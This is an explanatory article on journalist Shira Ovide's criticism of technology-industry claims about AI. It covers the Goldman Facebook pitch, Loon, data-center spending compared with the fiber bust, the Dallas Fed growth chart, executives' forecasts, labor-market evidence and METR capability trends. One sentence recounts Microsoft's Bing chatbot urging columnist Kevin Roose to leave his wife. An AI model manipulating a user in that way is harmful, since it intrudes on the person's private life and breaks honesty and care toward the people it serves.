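# Shira Ovide's criticism of the technology industry's claims about AI

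## Ovide's career and how she writes about technology

Shira Ovide is an American journalist who writes about technology for the people who use it rather than those who build it or invest in it. She wrote the newsletter On Tech for The New York Times and then started The Tech Friend at The Washington Post. She has challenged technology companies' claims that artificial intelligence justifies enormous spending, that it will transform everything, and that new AI products will improve daily life. In each case she objects to hype, meaning promotion that presents a technology's future benefits as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence shows. Well before chatbots, she made the same objection about a share sale and a fleet of balloons meant to provide internet access.

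### Career

Ovide grew up in Dayton, Ohio, earned a degree in political science at Haverford College and then studied at Columbia Journalism School. When the Post hired her, its editors wrote in a staff memo that as a child she had avidly read Zillions, a children's magazine from the publisher of Consumer Reports. The memo appeared in Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Ovide as help desk strategy editor*.

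Her first long job was at The Wall Street Journal and Dow Jones Newswires, which share an owner. The Post's editors say she spent nearly a decade there, while Talking Biz News reported more than a decade when she left the Times. She covered media companies, wrote for a blog about finance and deals, and reported on technology companies such as Twitter. In 2015 she moved to Bloomberg Opinion, where she wrote three to five columns a week, most of them based on data. She was a finalist for commentary in the 2019 Gerald Loeb Awards, which honor business journalism. Not all of her Bloomberg columns were hostile. One was headlined *I've Fallen Out of Love With Technology*, but after Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg first appeared before Congress, she judged that he had done fine and had handled many of the questions capably.

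Ovide launched On Tech at the Times in early 2020 and wrote it for two and a half years. On October 3, 2022, she joined the Post's Help Desk, a small team covering personal technology, to start and write a newsletter. *Washington Post makes changes to tech team* (Chris Roush, 2023) reproduces a March 2023 memo in which a Post editor describes The Tech Friend as a new twice-weekly newsletter. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, eight weeks after Ovide joined the Post, so the chatbot boom began after she left the Times.

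### The Facebook pitch and the email scam

In January 2011 the investment bank Goldman Sachs offered some of its richest clients a chance to buy shares in Facebook, which had not yet gone public. According to Dan Primack's *Is Goldman forgetting someone on Facebook deal?* (2011), Goldman wanted $1.5 billion from clients with a net worth of at least $10 million, each of whom had to invest $2 million or more and hold the shares for at least two years.

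The Journal's Deal Journal blog compared Goldman's email to these clients with a "Nigerian prince" email, an old fraud in which a stranger promises a fortune to whoever helps him move it. Goldman's bankers had asked for a time to discuss "a highly confidential and time sensitive investment" and wanted everything they revealed kept "strictly confidential". The Christian Science Monitor's *Investing in Facebook…Goldman-style* quoted the second phrase and remarked that any resemblance to a scam was purely coincidental. IndustryWeek's *Goldman Sachs, Facebook, Nigerian Princes and Enron* (2011) repeated Deal Journal's comparison and challenged readers to tell the two emails apart. IndustryWeek credited only the blog, but the Post's editors later named Ovide as the writer who had noticed the similarity.

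The comparison makes its point just by putting the two side by side, so nobody has to allege fraud. Without the bank's name, the message is a secretive, hurried request for a great deal of money. A reader who would delete it if it came from a stranger has to ask why a bank's letterhead should change that decision. Secrecy and hurry make an offer harder to check, whoever sends it.

In March 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned the public about unsolicited offers of unlisted shares in Facebook, Twitter and Groupon, after complaints about scams, as Fortune's *Nigerian scam 2.0* (2011) reported. Goldman had by then withdrawn its own offer to American clients. The bank blamed press attention, but Primack, in *Goldman Sachs* (2011), attributed the trouble to a rarely enforced SEC rule that the deal may have broken.

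None of this showed whether Facebook was a good investment. The offer was genuine, and Facebook went public the following year and grew into one of the most valuable companies in the world. A client who had treated the email as a scam would have missed a large gain. The method is good for exposing how sellers, including AI companies, try to persuade people, but it reveals almost nothing about the value of what they sell.

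### The case for boring technology

One theme of On Tech, according to the Post's editors, is that the best technology is often "the boring stuff". Ovide argued this most fully in On Tech's *Uncool can beat flashy tech* (November 20, 2020).

Her example was Loon, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to beam internet service to remote places from high-altitude balloons that acted as floating cellphone towers. She granted that the idea was thrilling but cited findings by The Information, a technology news publication, that Loon had unplanned expenses, including regularly replacing balloons, which ordinary networks do not have to do. She also noted that critics of a Loon project in Kenya had told one of her Times colleagues that most Kenyans already had internet access through conventional towers and cables. She acknowledged that Loon had helped in some places, including Puerto Rico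 after Hurricane Maria destroyed the cell towers there.

From this she drew a general question, whether flashy technology is "better and more financially viable than cheaper, simpler solutions", and answered it with two things that had brought far more people online in poorer countries. One was the bare-bones smartphone, at prices as low as $20. The other was inexpensive network equipment such as solar-powered poles, which hold internet wiring and carry signals to places that are hard to reach. A pole is dull to look at, but she pointed out that it takes sophisticated engineering, sensible business planning and some political skill to put one up. (A billionaire willing to pay for the network also helps, she added, and named India's Mukesh Ambani.)

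Ovide wrote that people and companies should dream big, but she objected that balloons and satellites "suck up attention and money" that cables might put to better use. She saw the same pattern in apps that failed to modernize elections while plain websites gave voters what they needed. She also saw it in health systems that bought software to predict patients' coronavirus risks, which she called creepy and possibly ineffective, when simple exposure apps could help people immediately.

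Her record on specific projects is mixed. Alphabet shut Loon down two months after the column, which strongly supported her view. But she had put satellite internet in the same class, and SpaceX's Starlink has since become a working business with millions of subscribers. A preference for cheap, incremental technology will usually be right, because most grand projects fail, but it will miss the occasional one that succeeds.

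In *Windows is no big deal. That's huge*, an On Tech column from June 2021, Ovide admitted that the imminent arrival of a new version of Windows had surprised her, though knowing such things was her job. The launch of Windows 8 had dominated her work at the Journal in 2012. Since then, phones had displaced the personal computer from the center of people's digital lives, and Microsoft had started updating Windows a little at a time, so users were in effect getting a new PC with every tweak. She argued that technology had become more important even as product launches mattered less. If that is right, the size of a launch is poor evidence of how much a product will matter. She also wrote fondly in the column about the first time she tapped the Uber app and a car appeared, and about booking a room while standing beside a hiking trail in northern England.

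### What a consumer columnist asks

Lori Montgomery, the Post's business editor, wrote in a 2023 hiring memo published by Roush that the Help Desk existed to make technology serve people "as consumers, citizens, workers and parents". The team was meant to empower people who use technology instead of promoting the latest gadget. Its intended reader already has a phone, is on a limited budget and has no stake in whether a technology company succeeds.

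The questions to ask about Loon depend on the reader. An investor can reasonably back a project that will probably fail if success would pay enough to cover the losses on others. An AI researcher or engineer wants to know whether something has been shown to be possible for the first time, and a balloon that does the work of a cell tower counts. Neither answer helps a person in Kenya who already has a working signal and wants to know what the service adds to the present one, what it will cost to keep running, and whether it works today. Ovide wrote her later essay on smartphones and her column on smart glasses (glasses with a camera, speakers or a display, usually connected to an AI assistant) with this buyer in mind. Her posts on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, are about spending that consumers did not choose.

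A consumer's questions, such as "does it work today", are hard to evade, and companies that sell to the public ought to be able to answer them. These questions are less useful when a technology is improving quickly, because the answers can change in six months. They also miss effects that reach people indirectly, through an employer or a laboratory. Someone who finds a chatbot unhelpful for planning dinner has learned very little about what it can do for a mathematician.

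### What counts as hype

A critic can call anything she dislikes "hype." Jascha Bareis, of the University of Fribourg, tries to define the word more precisely in *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study in the International Journal of Communication of how ChatGPT got its reputation. Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate, with a strong appeal to emotion, a promise of future value that is attractive but implausible, and that someone has exaggerated for their own advantage. Hype goes beyond ordinary exaggeration because it needs an audience, which makes journalists and users who pass the promise along part of it, and because the people who start it are not necessarily lying. On the second point, Bareis borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker does not care whether the statement is true.

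That second element makes his definition harder to apply than the plain one at the start of this section. Anyone can compare a promise with the evidence, but showing that the person who made it was opportunistic requires knowing something about their motives.

Bareis read three bodies of material, all from between November 2022 and August 2024:

- the websites of six chatbots (ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat), including archived versions that showed how the companies' descriptions changed;
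- posts, blogs and public statements by 17 prominent figures, most of them technology executives and investors;
- 86 New York Times articles, which he picked out of several hundred search results.

His main finding about the companies is that they presented language models as sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page invited users to "Ask me anything", and Meta's was similar, although these systems produce text by predicting likely sequences of words and the early ChatGPT could not look anything up. Google, IBM and Mistral designed more restrained pages. He also found that some Times coverage entertained more than it informed. Its writers featured chief executives prominently and dwelt on the uncanny, most famously when the columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. They also portrayed the companies' rivalry as a battle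 more than the executives themselves did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the Times that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.

Bareis's study is one scholar's close reading of one newspaper. He did not count how often each theme appeared or measure what readers came to believe, and he says he left out the financial side. His account of the technology is also dated, as he partly concedes in a note that many chatbots could consult the web by 2025. The list of 17 is the weakest part because it groups men who run AI companies with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who have warned of catastrophe and were not selling chatbots. The charge of opportunism is much harder to support against those two. Bareis's criticism of the Times does not cover Ovide, because he excluded newsletters from his sample and she had left the Times before the sample begins.

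Bareis does, however, raise a difficulty for Ovide's kind of journalism, which checks promises against evidence. He thinks the effective way to defeat hype is to ignore the people who produce it, because any engagement, even criticism that their claims are implausible, gives them the attention they depend on. Ovide's best reply may be the balloon column, where she wrote as much about cheap phones and poles as about Loon and asked readers to shift their attention to the phones and poles. Bareis quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe making a similar point, that putting too much hope in new technologies means investing too little in less glamorous things such as infrastructure and maintenance. Still, a consumer columnist can't really stay silent, because her readers will see the advertisement whether or not she writes about it.

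### The Post's owner and the 2026 layoffs

Amazon founder Jeff Bezos bought the Post for $250 million in 2013, which creates a conflict of interest when the paper covers Amazon. Ovide covers the company, and at the Times she had devoted an issue of On Tech to research on bogus product reviews on its site. Press reports describe Bezos intervening in the Post's opinion pages, where he stopped an endorsement of Kamala Harris in 2024 and later ordered a focus on personal liberties and free markets. They do not describe interference in technology coverage. Caroline O'Donovan, who reported on Amazon for the Post, said readers were often surprised that the paper covered the company so closely.

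O'Donovan lost her job on February 4, 2026, when the executive editor, Matt Murray, announced cuts in every department, as the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026). GeekWire, citing the Times, reported that more than 300 of roughly 800 journalists lost their jobs. Twelve days later, CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) gave a higher figure of nearly half the newsroom. Murray said one cause was that traffic from online search had fallen by nearly half in three years, which he attributed partly to generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code in response to a request.

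The Post cut its consumer technology team heavily. It laid off Geoffrey Fowler, its technology columnist since 2017 (Roush, *Washington Post tech columnist Fowler among the layoffs*, 2026), and Heather Kelly, who covered technology in everyday life (Roush, *Tech reporter Kelly among Washington Post layoffs*, 2026). Fowler said most of the San Francisco bureau was gone. Murray nonetheless told staff that technology would be one of the paper's priorities. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Laid Off One Third of Its Staff* (2026) reported that promise alongside O'Donovan's dismissal.

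These reports do not name Ovide among the journalists laid off. That is weak evidence that she stayed, since they name only a few of the hundreds who left. Her last posts with a known date, on the social network Bluesky, are from about September and October 2025. Her position at the Post since the layoffs is unconfirmed.

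## Spending on AI data centers and the comparison with the dot-com crash

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a "factory" that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. AI infrastructure means the data centers, chips and power supply that AI runs on, and a gigawatt, or a billion watts, measures how much electricity they draw at any moment. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post on his blog, Altman conceded that the plan would be extremely difficult and take years, but he expected it to be "the coolest and most important infrastructure project ever".

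He first pointed to demand, writing that people's use of AI had grown astonishingly. He thought almost everyone would want more AI working for them, so access to it might one day count as a human right. Both running the models and training better ones take computing power. With 10 gigawatts, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and a world short of computing power would have to choose between them. He also wrote that more computing power is the key to more revenue. The Decoder, a technology news site, connected the post with Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia sells the chips that fill most AI data centers, so much of that money could come back to it as sales.

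Altman offers no reason to think that 10 gigawatts would be enough to cure cancer, or that computing power is what cancer research lacks. The dilemma is also odd on his own terms, because at a gigawatt a week, the second 10 gigawatts would arrive ten weeks after the first.

Altman's proposed gigawatt a week adds up to 52 gigawatts a year, which would use about 455 terawatt-hours annually if run without pause. Americans used roughly 4,100 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Each year's output from the factory would therefore need about 11 percent of the country's present consumption, and nine years' output would need all of it. The true American share would be lower, since Altman wanted to build "a lot of this" in the United States, not all of it, and data centers don't run at full capacity every hour. Even so, he was proposing to add about as much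 demand each year as all the country's data centers together could have by 2030. Washington Post journalists quoted in beSpacific's *Is a giant data center planned for your area* cited projections that those data centers could take more than 10 percent of the country's power by then.

### "Infrastructure" and "factories"

In Bluesky posts from the fall of 2025, Ovide objected to the words "infrastructure" and "factory," arguing that they suggest public works and jobs in a way that "data center" and "power plant" do not.

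The job figures support Ovide's criticism. The average Virginia data center needs about 50 people to keep it running, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026), while construction employs as many as 1,500 at its peak and lasts 12 to 18 months. Most of the jobs therefore end when the building opens. Data center construction may also draw workers away from other projects. Anirban Basu, chief economist of a construction trade group, said in *The AI boom is so huge it's causing shortages everywhere else*, a 2026 Post article, that there were too few electricians and other skilled workers to build both data centers and complex projects such as apartment buildings and health care facilities. Contractors put the data centers first because they pay better. Axios took the more favorable view that data centers were supporting the construction industry, since they had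 added more than $21 billion to private construction spending in a year when the rest of the industry shrank by over $100 billion.

The industry has a technical defense of the word "factory". NVIDIA's *AI Factories Are Redefining Data Centers* argues that ordinary data centers weren't designed for AI, and that a model reasoning through a problem in several steps can use up to 100 times as much computing power as one that answers directly. That is a fair reason to want a new name for a specialized building, but it has no bearing on how many people work there. Altman uses "factory" differently, to mean a system for producing data centers. OpenAI (2025) argued in a policy blueprint that free societies build infrastructure because people want or need it. Many people want ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean the neighbors of a data center want the building. Still, the word "infrastructure" is hard to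 avoid, and Ovide herself wrote of "AI infrastructure costs" in an article the following summer.

She also joked about the electricity, comparing Manhattan's consumption with one use for some of that power, making videos of fake bunnies. An AI-made clip of rabbits on a trampoline had fooled many viewers that summer. It is uncertain which announcement prompted the joke, but OpenAI's is the most likely. The day after Altman's post, *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025) compared the company's plans with the combined demand of New York City and San Diego. Ovide's joke and Altman's cancer example each pick an extreme use of the chips, one silly and one noble, so neither shows what the average gigawatt will be used for.

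### The size of the bill

Ovide made the argument at more length in a Post column of November 7, 2025, *The AI spending frenzy is so huge that it makes no sense*. She calculated from the companies' financial disclosures that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had spent roughly $360 billion in a year on big-ticket projects, including data centers and the equipment inside them. That sum would pay for about four years of SNAP, the federal program that helps 42 million Americans buy food. When she wrote, a government shutdown had left the program's status uncertain.

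The comparison gives readers some sense of the amount, as she intended, but shareholders' money would not otherwise have gone to groceries for the poor. The $360 billion also covers large projects in general, so it overstates what the four companies spent on AI alone.

Ovide declined to guess whether the spending was an investment bubble, meaning spending or share prices driven by expectations that later revenue does not meet. "Is it a bubble? Eh, who knows," she wrote, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *'Stratospheric' AI Spending By Four Wealthy Companies Reaches $360B*. "But it is completely bonkers." She cited a Barclays estimate that all the AI data centers then announced or under construction would, at full capacity, use as much electricity as 44 million American households. At about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a household, that is about 460 terawatt-hours a year. One year's output of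 Altman's proposed factory would use almost exactly that much, so he was proposing to repeat the whole industry's existing plans every year.

Spending has since risen sharply. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* that the four biggest spenders spent just over $200 billion in 2024 and were on course for nearly $700 billion in 2026. ("Hyperscalers" are the companies that run the largest data centers.) Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought spending was nowhere near its peak, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year*, though Huang has the most to gain if buyers believe him.

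### What happened to the fiber builders

Ovide's main historical argument, also from the Bluesky posts, is that much of the capital, jobs and companies behind a technology can disappear even if the technology becomes as big as its promoters predicted. She pointed to fiber-optic cable, which carries internet traffic as pulses of light.

Bloomberg's *'I Believe It's a Bubble'* (2025) opens with a passage from late 2000 in which the writer George Gilder announced that fiber optics was transforming culture, economics and politics far more thoroughly than the computer had. He was largely right about how much high-speed networks would matter. By then telecommunications companies had spent over $100 billion building them, according to *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), from the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc. That is perhaps $190 billion in today's money, or about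 what four companies spent in 2024 alone.

Fortune (2025) reported that telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber across the United States, partly because the telephone company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. At the rate WorldCom claimed, it would have grown nearly 2,000-fold in three years. At the actual rate, it would grow eightfold in that time and take about eleven years to reach the level WorldCom's claim implied.

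Few of the builders could wait that long. 360networks filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Global Crossing filed in 2002, as did WorldCom after an accounting fraud. Four years after the crash, 85 to 95 percent of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused.

The fiber example shows that an important technology can still be a bad investment. Supporters of AI spending usually justify it by the technology's importance, but an investor also has to be right about when the revenue will arrive and which company will collect it. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, made the same distinction to Ovide in 2026. He told her he did not think AI was going away, but it wasn't clear to him that "these guys are going to make money on it".

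The dot-com crash is still only one precedent, and in others heavy early spending paid off. Investors grumbled about Amazon's early spending on cloud computing, which became its most profitable business. The comparison is useful for judging AI only if the two booms are similar in details such as the size of the spending, how companies pay for it and how long the equipment lasts.

### Railroads, cash and short-lived chips

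As a share of gross domestic product (GDP), spending on AI data centers has passed spending on fiber but probably not on railroads. In July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), put it at about 20 percent of the railroads' peak by that measure. He also cited another analyst's estimate that AI spending, including its knock-on effects, might reach 2 percent of American GDP that year. The 2026 total of about $700 billion is a little over 2 percent without those effects, though some of that money goes abroad. Because company spending has nearly doubled, Kedrosky's 20 percent would now be closer to 40. An article reposted by Low (2026) ranked the AI build-out behind only the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 as a share of GDP. Such rankings depend heavily on whether they use a project's peak year or its average.

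The history of the railroads only partly supports the case for the spending. Investors in the later 1800s built thousands of miles of track for traffic that never came, but the useful lines ran for generations. Kedrosky argues that AI data centers won't. He called them short-lived facilities that need frequent new hardware, and wrote that "we aren't building century-long infrastructure". This makes bad timing more expensive than it was for fiber. A cable that was unused in 2002 could carry video in 2010, but a chip that sits idle for eight years is nearly worthless. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value.

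The fiber comparison looked weakest on financing. In a16z's *Why This Isn't the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026), Martin Casado, whose firm invests in AI companies, contrasted WorldCom's $40 billion of debt with the hundreds of billions of dollars on the balance sheets of today's technology giants. Ovide had made much the same point in her November column, writing that these companies mostly "make so much money that they can afford to go bananas".

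In *The biggest gamble in the U.S. economy is starting to look riskier* (2026), published in the Washington Post at the start of August, Ovide reported that some technology companies could no longer pay for their AI spending out of current income. Google, she wrote, had spent $1.15 on chips, land and other large purchases for every dollar of cash its business generated in the previous three months. It borrowed money and sold stock to cover part of the gap. Analysts expected Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle all to have negative free cash flow in 2027, meaning that their expenses and AI infrastructure costs would exceed the cash they brought in. The Post put the five companies' combined free cash flow at almost zero for 2026 and minus $125 billion for 2027, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle Expect a Negative Cash Flow* (2026).

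All five companies still report profits, and their accounting is legitimate. A company that pays $100 for equipment with a five-year life spends the money at once but records a cost of $20 a year. The reported profits are accurate as long as the equipment earns enough to justify its cost over those five years, which Kedrosky doubts.

Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* reports that the companies are getting the rest of the cash by buying back fewer of their own shares, issuing new ones, borrowing and drawing on savings. Oracle went furthest, beginning a $20 billion share sale in February 2026.

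Casado's contrast is therefore weaker, but it still holds. If the five companies spend $700 billion again in 2027 and fall $125 billion short, their existing businesses will still cover more than 80 percent of that spending. Global Crossing had no search engine or online store to cover a shortfall. The companies most like Global Crossing are probably the smaller ones that build data centers for others, such as CoreWeave, which has a $15 billion site under construction in Ellendale, North Dakota, according to The Week's *Supersized*.

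### Falling shares and full data centers

People who argue about an AI bubble often mean different things by it. Slashdot's *There Isn't an AI Bubble* summarizes an article by the entrepreneur Faisal Hoque, who separates a speculative bubble, in which share prices rise far above what companies are worth, from an infrastructure bubble, in which companies build capacity that may not be fully used. Either can happen alone, since shares can collapse while every data center is busy, and a company can overbuild even if its shares were never expensive.

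American shares reached a record on June 2, 2026. By August, Ovide reported, investors in the worst-hit stocks, including Nvidia and Oracle, had together lost trillions of dollars. One strategist she quoted thought the panic was out of control. Yet AI companies were buying so many chips that other manufacturers could not get enough, and Apple and Microsoft had raised the prices of phones, laptops and game consoles. Household electric bills were rising in areas with many data centers. Fiber caused no similar shortages or price increases in 2002, when the problem was a glut.

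The shortage already makes laptops more expensive for readers of Ovide's consumer column, whether or not the investment eventually succeeds, so this part of her criticism doesn't depend on a forecast. But the shortage also counts against the idea that companies have already overbuilt, though it doesn't show whether they will. One person interviewed by Scientific American expected computing power to stay somewhat scarce, but warned that a company wants to build exactly as much as it needs and can't forecast how much that is.

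The industry replies that demand exists and is growing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company had a "clear line of sight to strong financial returns", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *America's biggest companies are burning cash on AI. It's risky for everyone* (2026), a reprint of Ovide's August article. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reads almost like a correction to Altman's post of the year before. It argues that infrastructure's value does not come from its size, and that as AI gets cheaper, more work becomes worth giving to it, which brings in revenue and shows the company how much to build.

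Nvidia's strong chip sales do little to answer Ovide, because they largely consist of the data center spending at issue. Corning, the biggest maker of optical fiber, also had full order books in 2000, the year the dot-com crash began. Spending by the people and businesses that use AI would be better evidence. In February, Patience (2026) found in *AI Capex 2026* that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their revenue rapidly but together still took in only a fraction of what others were spending on data centers on their behalf. In August, Ovide likewise acknowledged that AI-related sales were soaring at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but judged that costs largely outweighed them. Reported profits also need careful reading, since half of Google's and Amazon's "blowout AI profits" had come from their stakes in Anthropic rather than from their own operations, according to a Fortune report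 that Goldman pointed readers to in April.

None of this rules out a payoff, but it raises the amount of new revenue AI has to produce. Critics quoted in The Washington Post's *The AI boom is so huge it's causing shortages everywhere else* worried that the investment could now succeed only if AI reshaped life, work and the economy enough to bring these companies enormous new profits.

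## Forecasts that AI will transform the economy or end humanity

The people who run AI companies predict that AI will transform the economy, and some also warn that it could kill everyone. Ovide's only confirmed comment on such forecasts is a joke on Bluesky in the fall of 2025 about a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article that put human extinction on an economic chart.

### The Dallas Fed's chart

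*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Wynne and Derr, includes a chart of American GDP per person, a rough measure of living standards. The chart covers 1870 to 2024 and then shows four projections to 2050.

An orange line extends the past trend in GDP per person. GDP per person has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. At that rate it doubles about every 37 years. The line represents a future in which AI, like earlier inventions, keeps growth at its usual pace.

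The red and purple lines show two versions of a "technological singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. In the red one, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the purple one, they turn malevolent and humanity dies out. Wynne and Derr saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. Richey criticized the chart in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complaining that no model lay behind these two lines and calling them "fan fiction". The purple line also fails mathematically, because GDP per person in a world without people is zero divided by zero.

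The green line shows the scenario that Wynne and Derr called more reasonable, in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. If GDP per person grows by 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.9 over that decade, it ends up about 3 percent higher than it otherwise would (1.022¹⁰ ÷ 1.019¹⁰ ≈ 1.03). Growth then returns to its usual rate, but GDP per person stays 3 percent higher. GDP per person was about $86,000 in 2024 and would reach roughly $140,000 by 2050 on the orange line, before inflation, so the extra 3 percent would be worth about $4,000 a year. Wynne and Derr described the effect as "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

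The chart is an obvious target for a joke because two economists drew a 3 percent gain and the end of the species on the same axes. The joke is fair, since the chart makes all its lines look equally well founded, and anyone who sees it without the text can't tell that the economists discounted two of them. But the joke doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, and it is not a stated position on the question. The chart couldn't settle the question either, because the record since 1870 contains no machine more intelligent than people. The article also carries a notice that its views are only those of its two authors, so it is weak evidence of what the Federal Reserve believes.

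The green line deserves more criticism than the purple one. Wynne and Derr took 0.3 points from the bottom of a range estimated by economists at Goldman Sachs, which runs up to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. Over ten years, the median would leave GDP per person about 16 percent higher, and the top about 34 percent higher. The chart goes from the most cautious of these estimates to a paradise scenario and leaves out the outcomes between them, where much of the serious disagreement lies.

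Wynne and Derr said the green line could prove too low if AI helped people discover new ideas, which could raise the growth rate itself for as long as the discoveries continued. Helping people do their present work faster would raise output only once. They cited research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that scientists' productivity had declined in many fields, and suggested that AI might reverse this. Even an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year would add up to about 8 percent by 2050 if it lasted until then.

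### What the executives predicted

AI executives' forecasts mostly belong near the red line. Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to their predictions, suggests that the industry may have no choice but to promise paradise because it needs hundreds of billions of dollars. That motive is a reason to check the forecasts, though it doesn't make them false. Several of them are very hard to check.

In September 2024 Altman wrote that we might have superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, "in a few thousand days". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, it would arrive between March 2030 and June 2038. He added that it might take longer, so there is no date on which he would be wrong. To make the forecast testable, he would have to set a final date and name something a superintelligence could do that no group of people could.

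In September 2025 Musk said there might be "AI smarter than any single human at anything as soon as next year". Read literally, that forecast fails if even one person still beats every AI system at one task. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. That falls short of "anything", but a forecast limited to most programming tests would look fairly accurate.

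In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Testing that prediction requires guessing what biologists would have achieved without AI, though he also named some results that people could look for, including the defeat of most diseases. His forecast about jobs is much easier to check. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

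Readers in 2030 will be able to tell whether Amodei's warning was roughly right, because its last deadline is May of that year and the US government publishes the unemployment rate every month. The low end of his range is 10 percent, the same as the peak after the 2008 financial crisis. Checking the part about entry-level jobs would require an agreed count of such jobs and some way to separate AI's effect from that of interest rates or a recession. Amodei also said only that these things "could" happen, so his statement wouldn't be strictly false if they didn't.

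### Jobs so far

By the spring of 2026 there was no sign of unemployment on that scale. Slashdot's *US Layoffs Haven't Increased, and New Tech Industry Hiring Balances Firings* cited a Washington Post report that layoffs were roughly at or below pre-pandemic levels and affected about 1.2 percent of employed people in March. But layoffs had risen markedly in the information industry. Meta gave notice to nearly 8,000 people in May, about a tenth of its staff, and attributed the cuts partly to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that such announcements, and the reasons companies give for them, can mislead people about what is wrong with the job market. Companies sound more impressive when they say AI made workers unnecessary than when they say they hired too many.

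Layoff figures don't count jobs that employers never offered, and young people would first feel AI's effect through this lack of openings. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up from 4 percent three years earlier. It judged that AI might be part of the cause but that the evidence fell short of an "AI jobs apocalypse".

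Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes conflicting findings from economists who try to isolate AI's effect on employment. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from the company ADP and found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but changed little among older ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used a public survey, which covers far fewer people, and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so some of the apparent effect of AI probably has an earlier cause.

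Economists and technology executives have moved closer together on whether AI will cause mass job losses. Economists had long largely dismissed the idea, but The Star reported in April that this was changing (*Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, 2026). A month later, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was "changing the narrative". Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, likewise wrote that technology executives "may have stopped predicting the death of jobs".

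The forecasts are still far apart. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasted Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment with Goldman Sachs's forecast that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point during the transition. In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, Governor Michael Barr said that AI's long-run effects were likely to be "profoundly positive" but that it might deeply disrupt labor markets first. The 2026 figures do not rule out Goldman's forecast or Barr's. Amodei's forecast, his most testable, has more than three years to run, so if he drops it now, he will do so before anyone can check whether it was right.

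### A famous proof and a modest rise in software

The best evidence against doubters is what AI can do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is evidence against the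 view that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

METR's findings suggest that such results are part of a trend. In the same November report, it estimated the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. This rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same month, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Wynne and Derr thought AI might raise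 the growth rate itself in this way.

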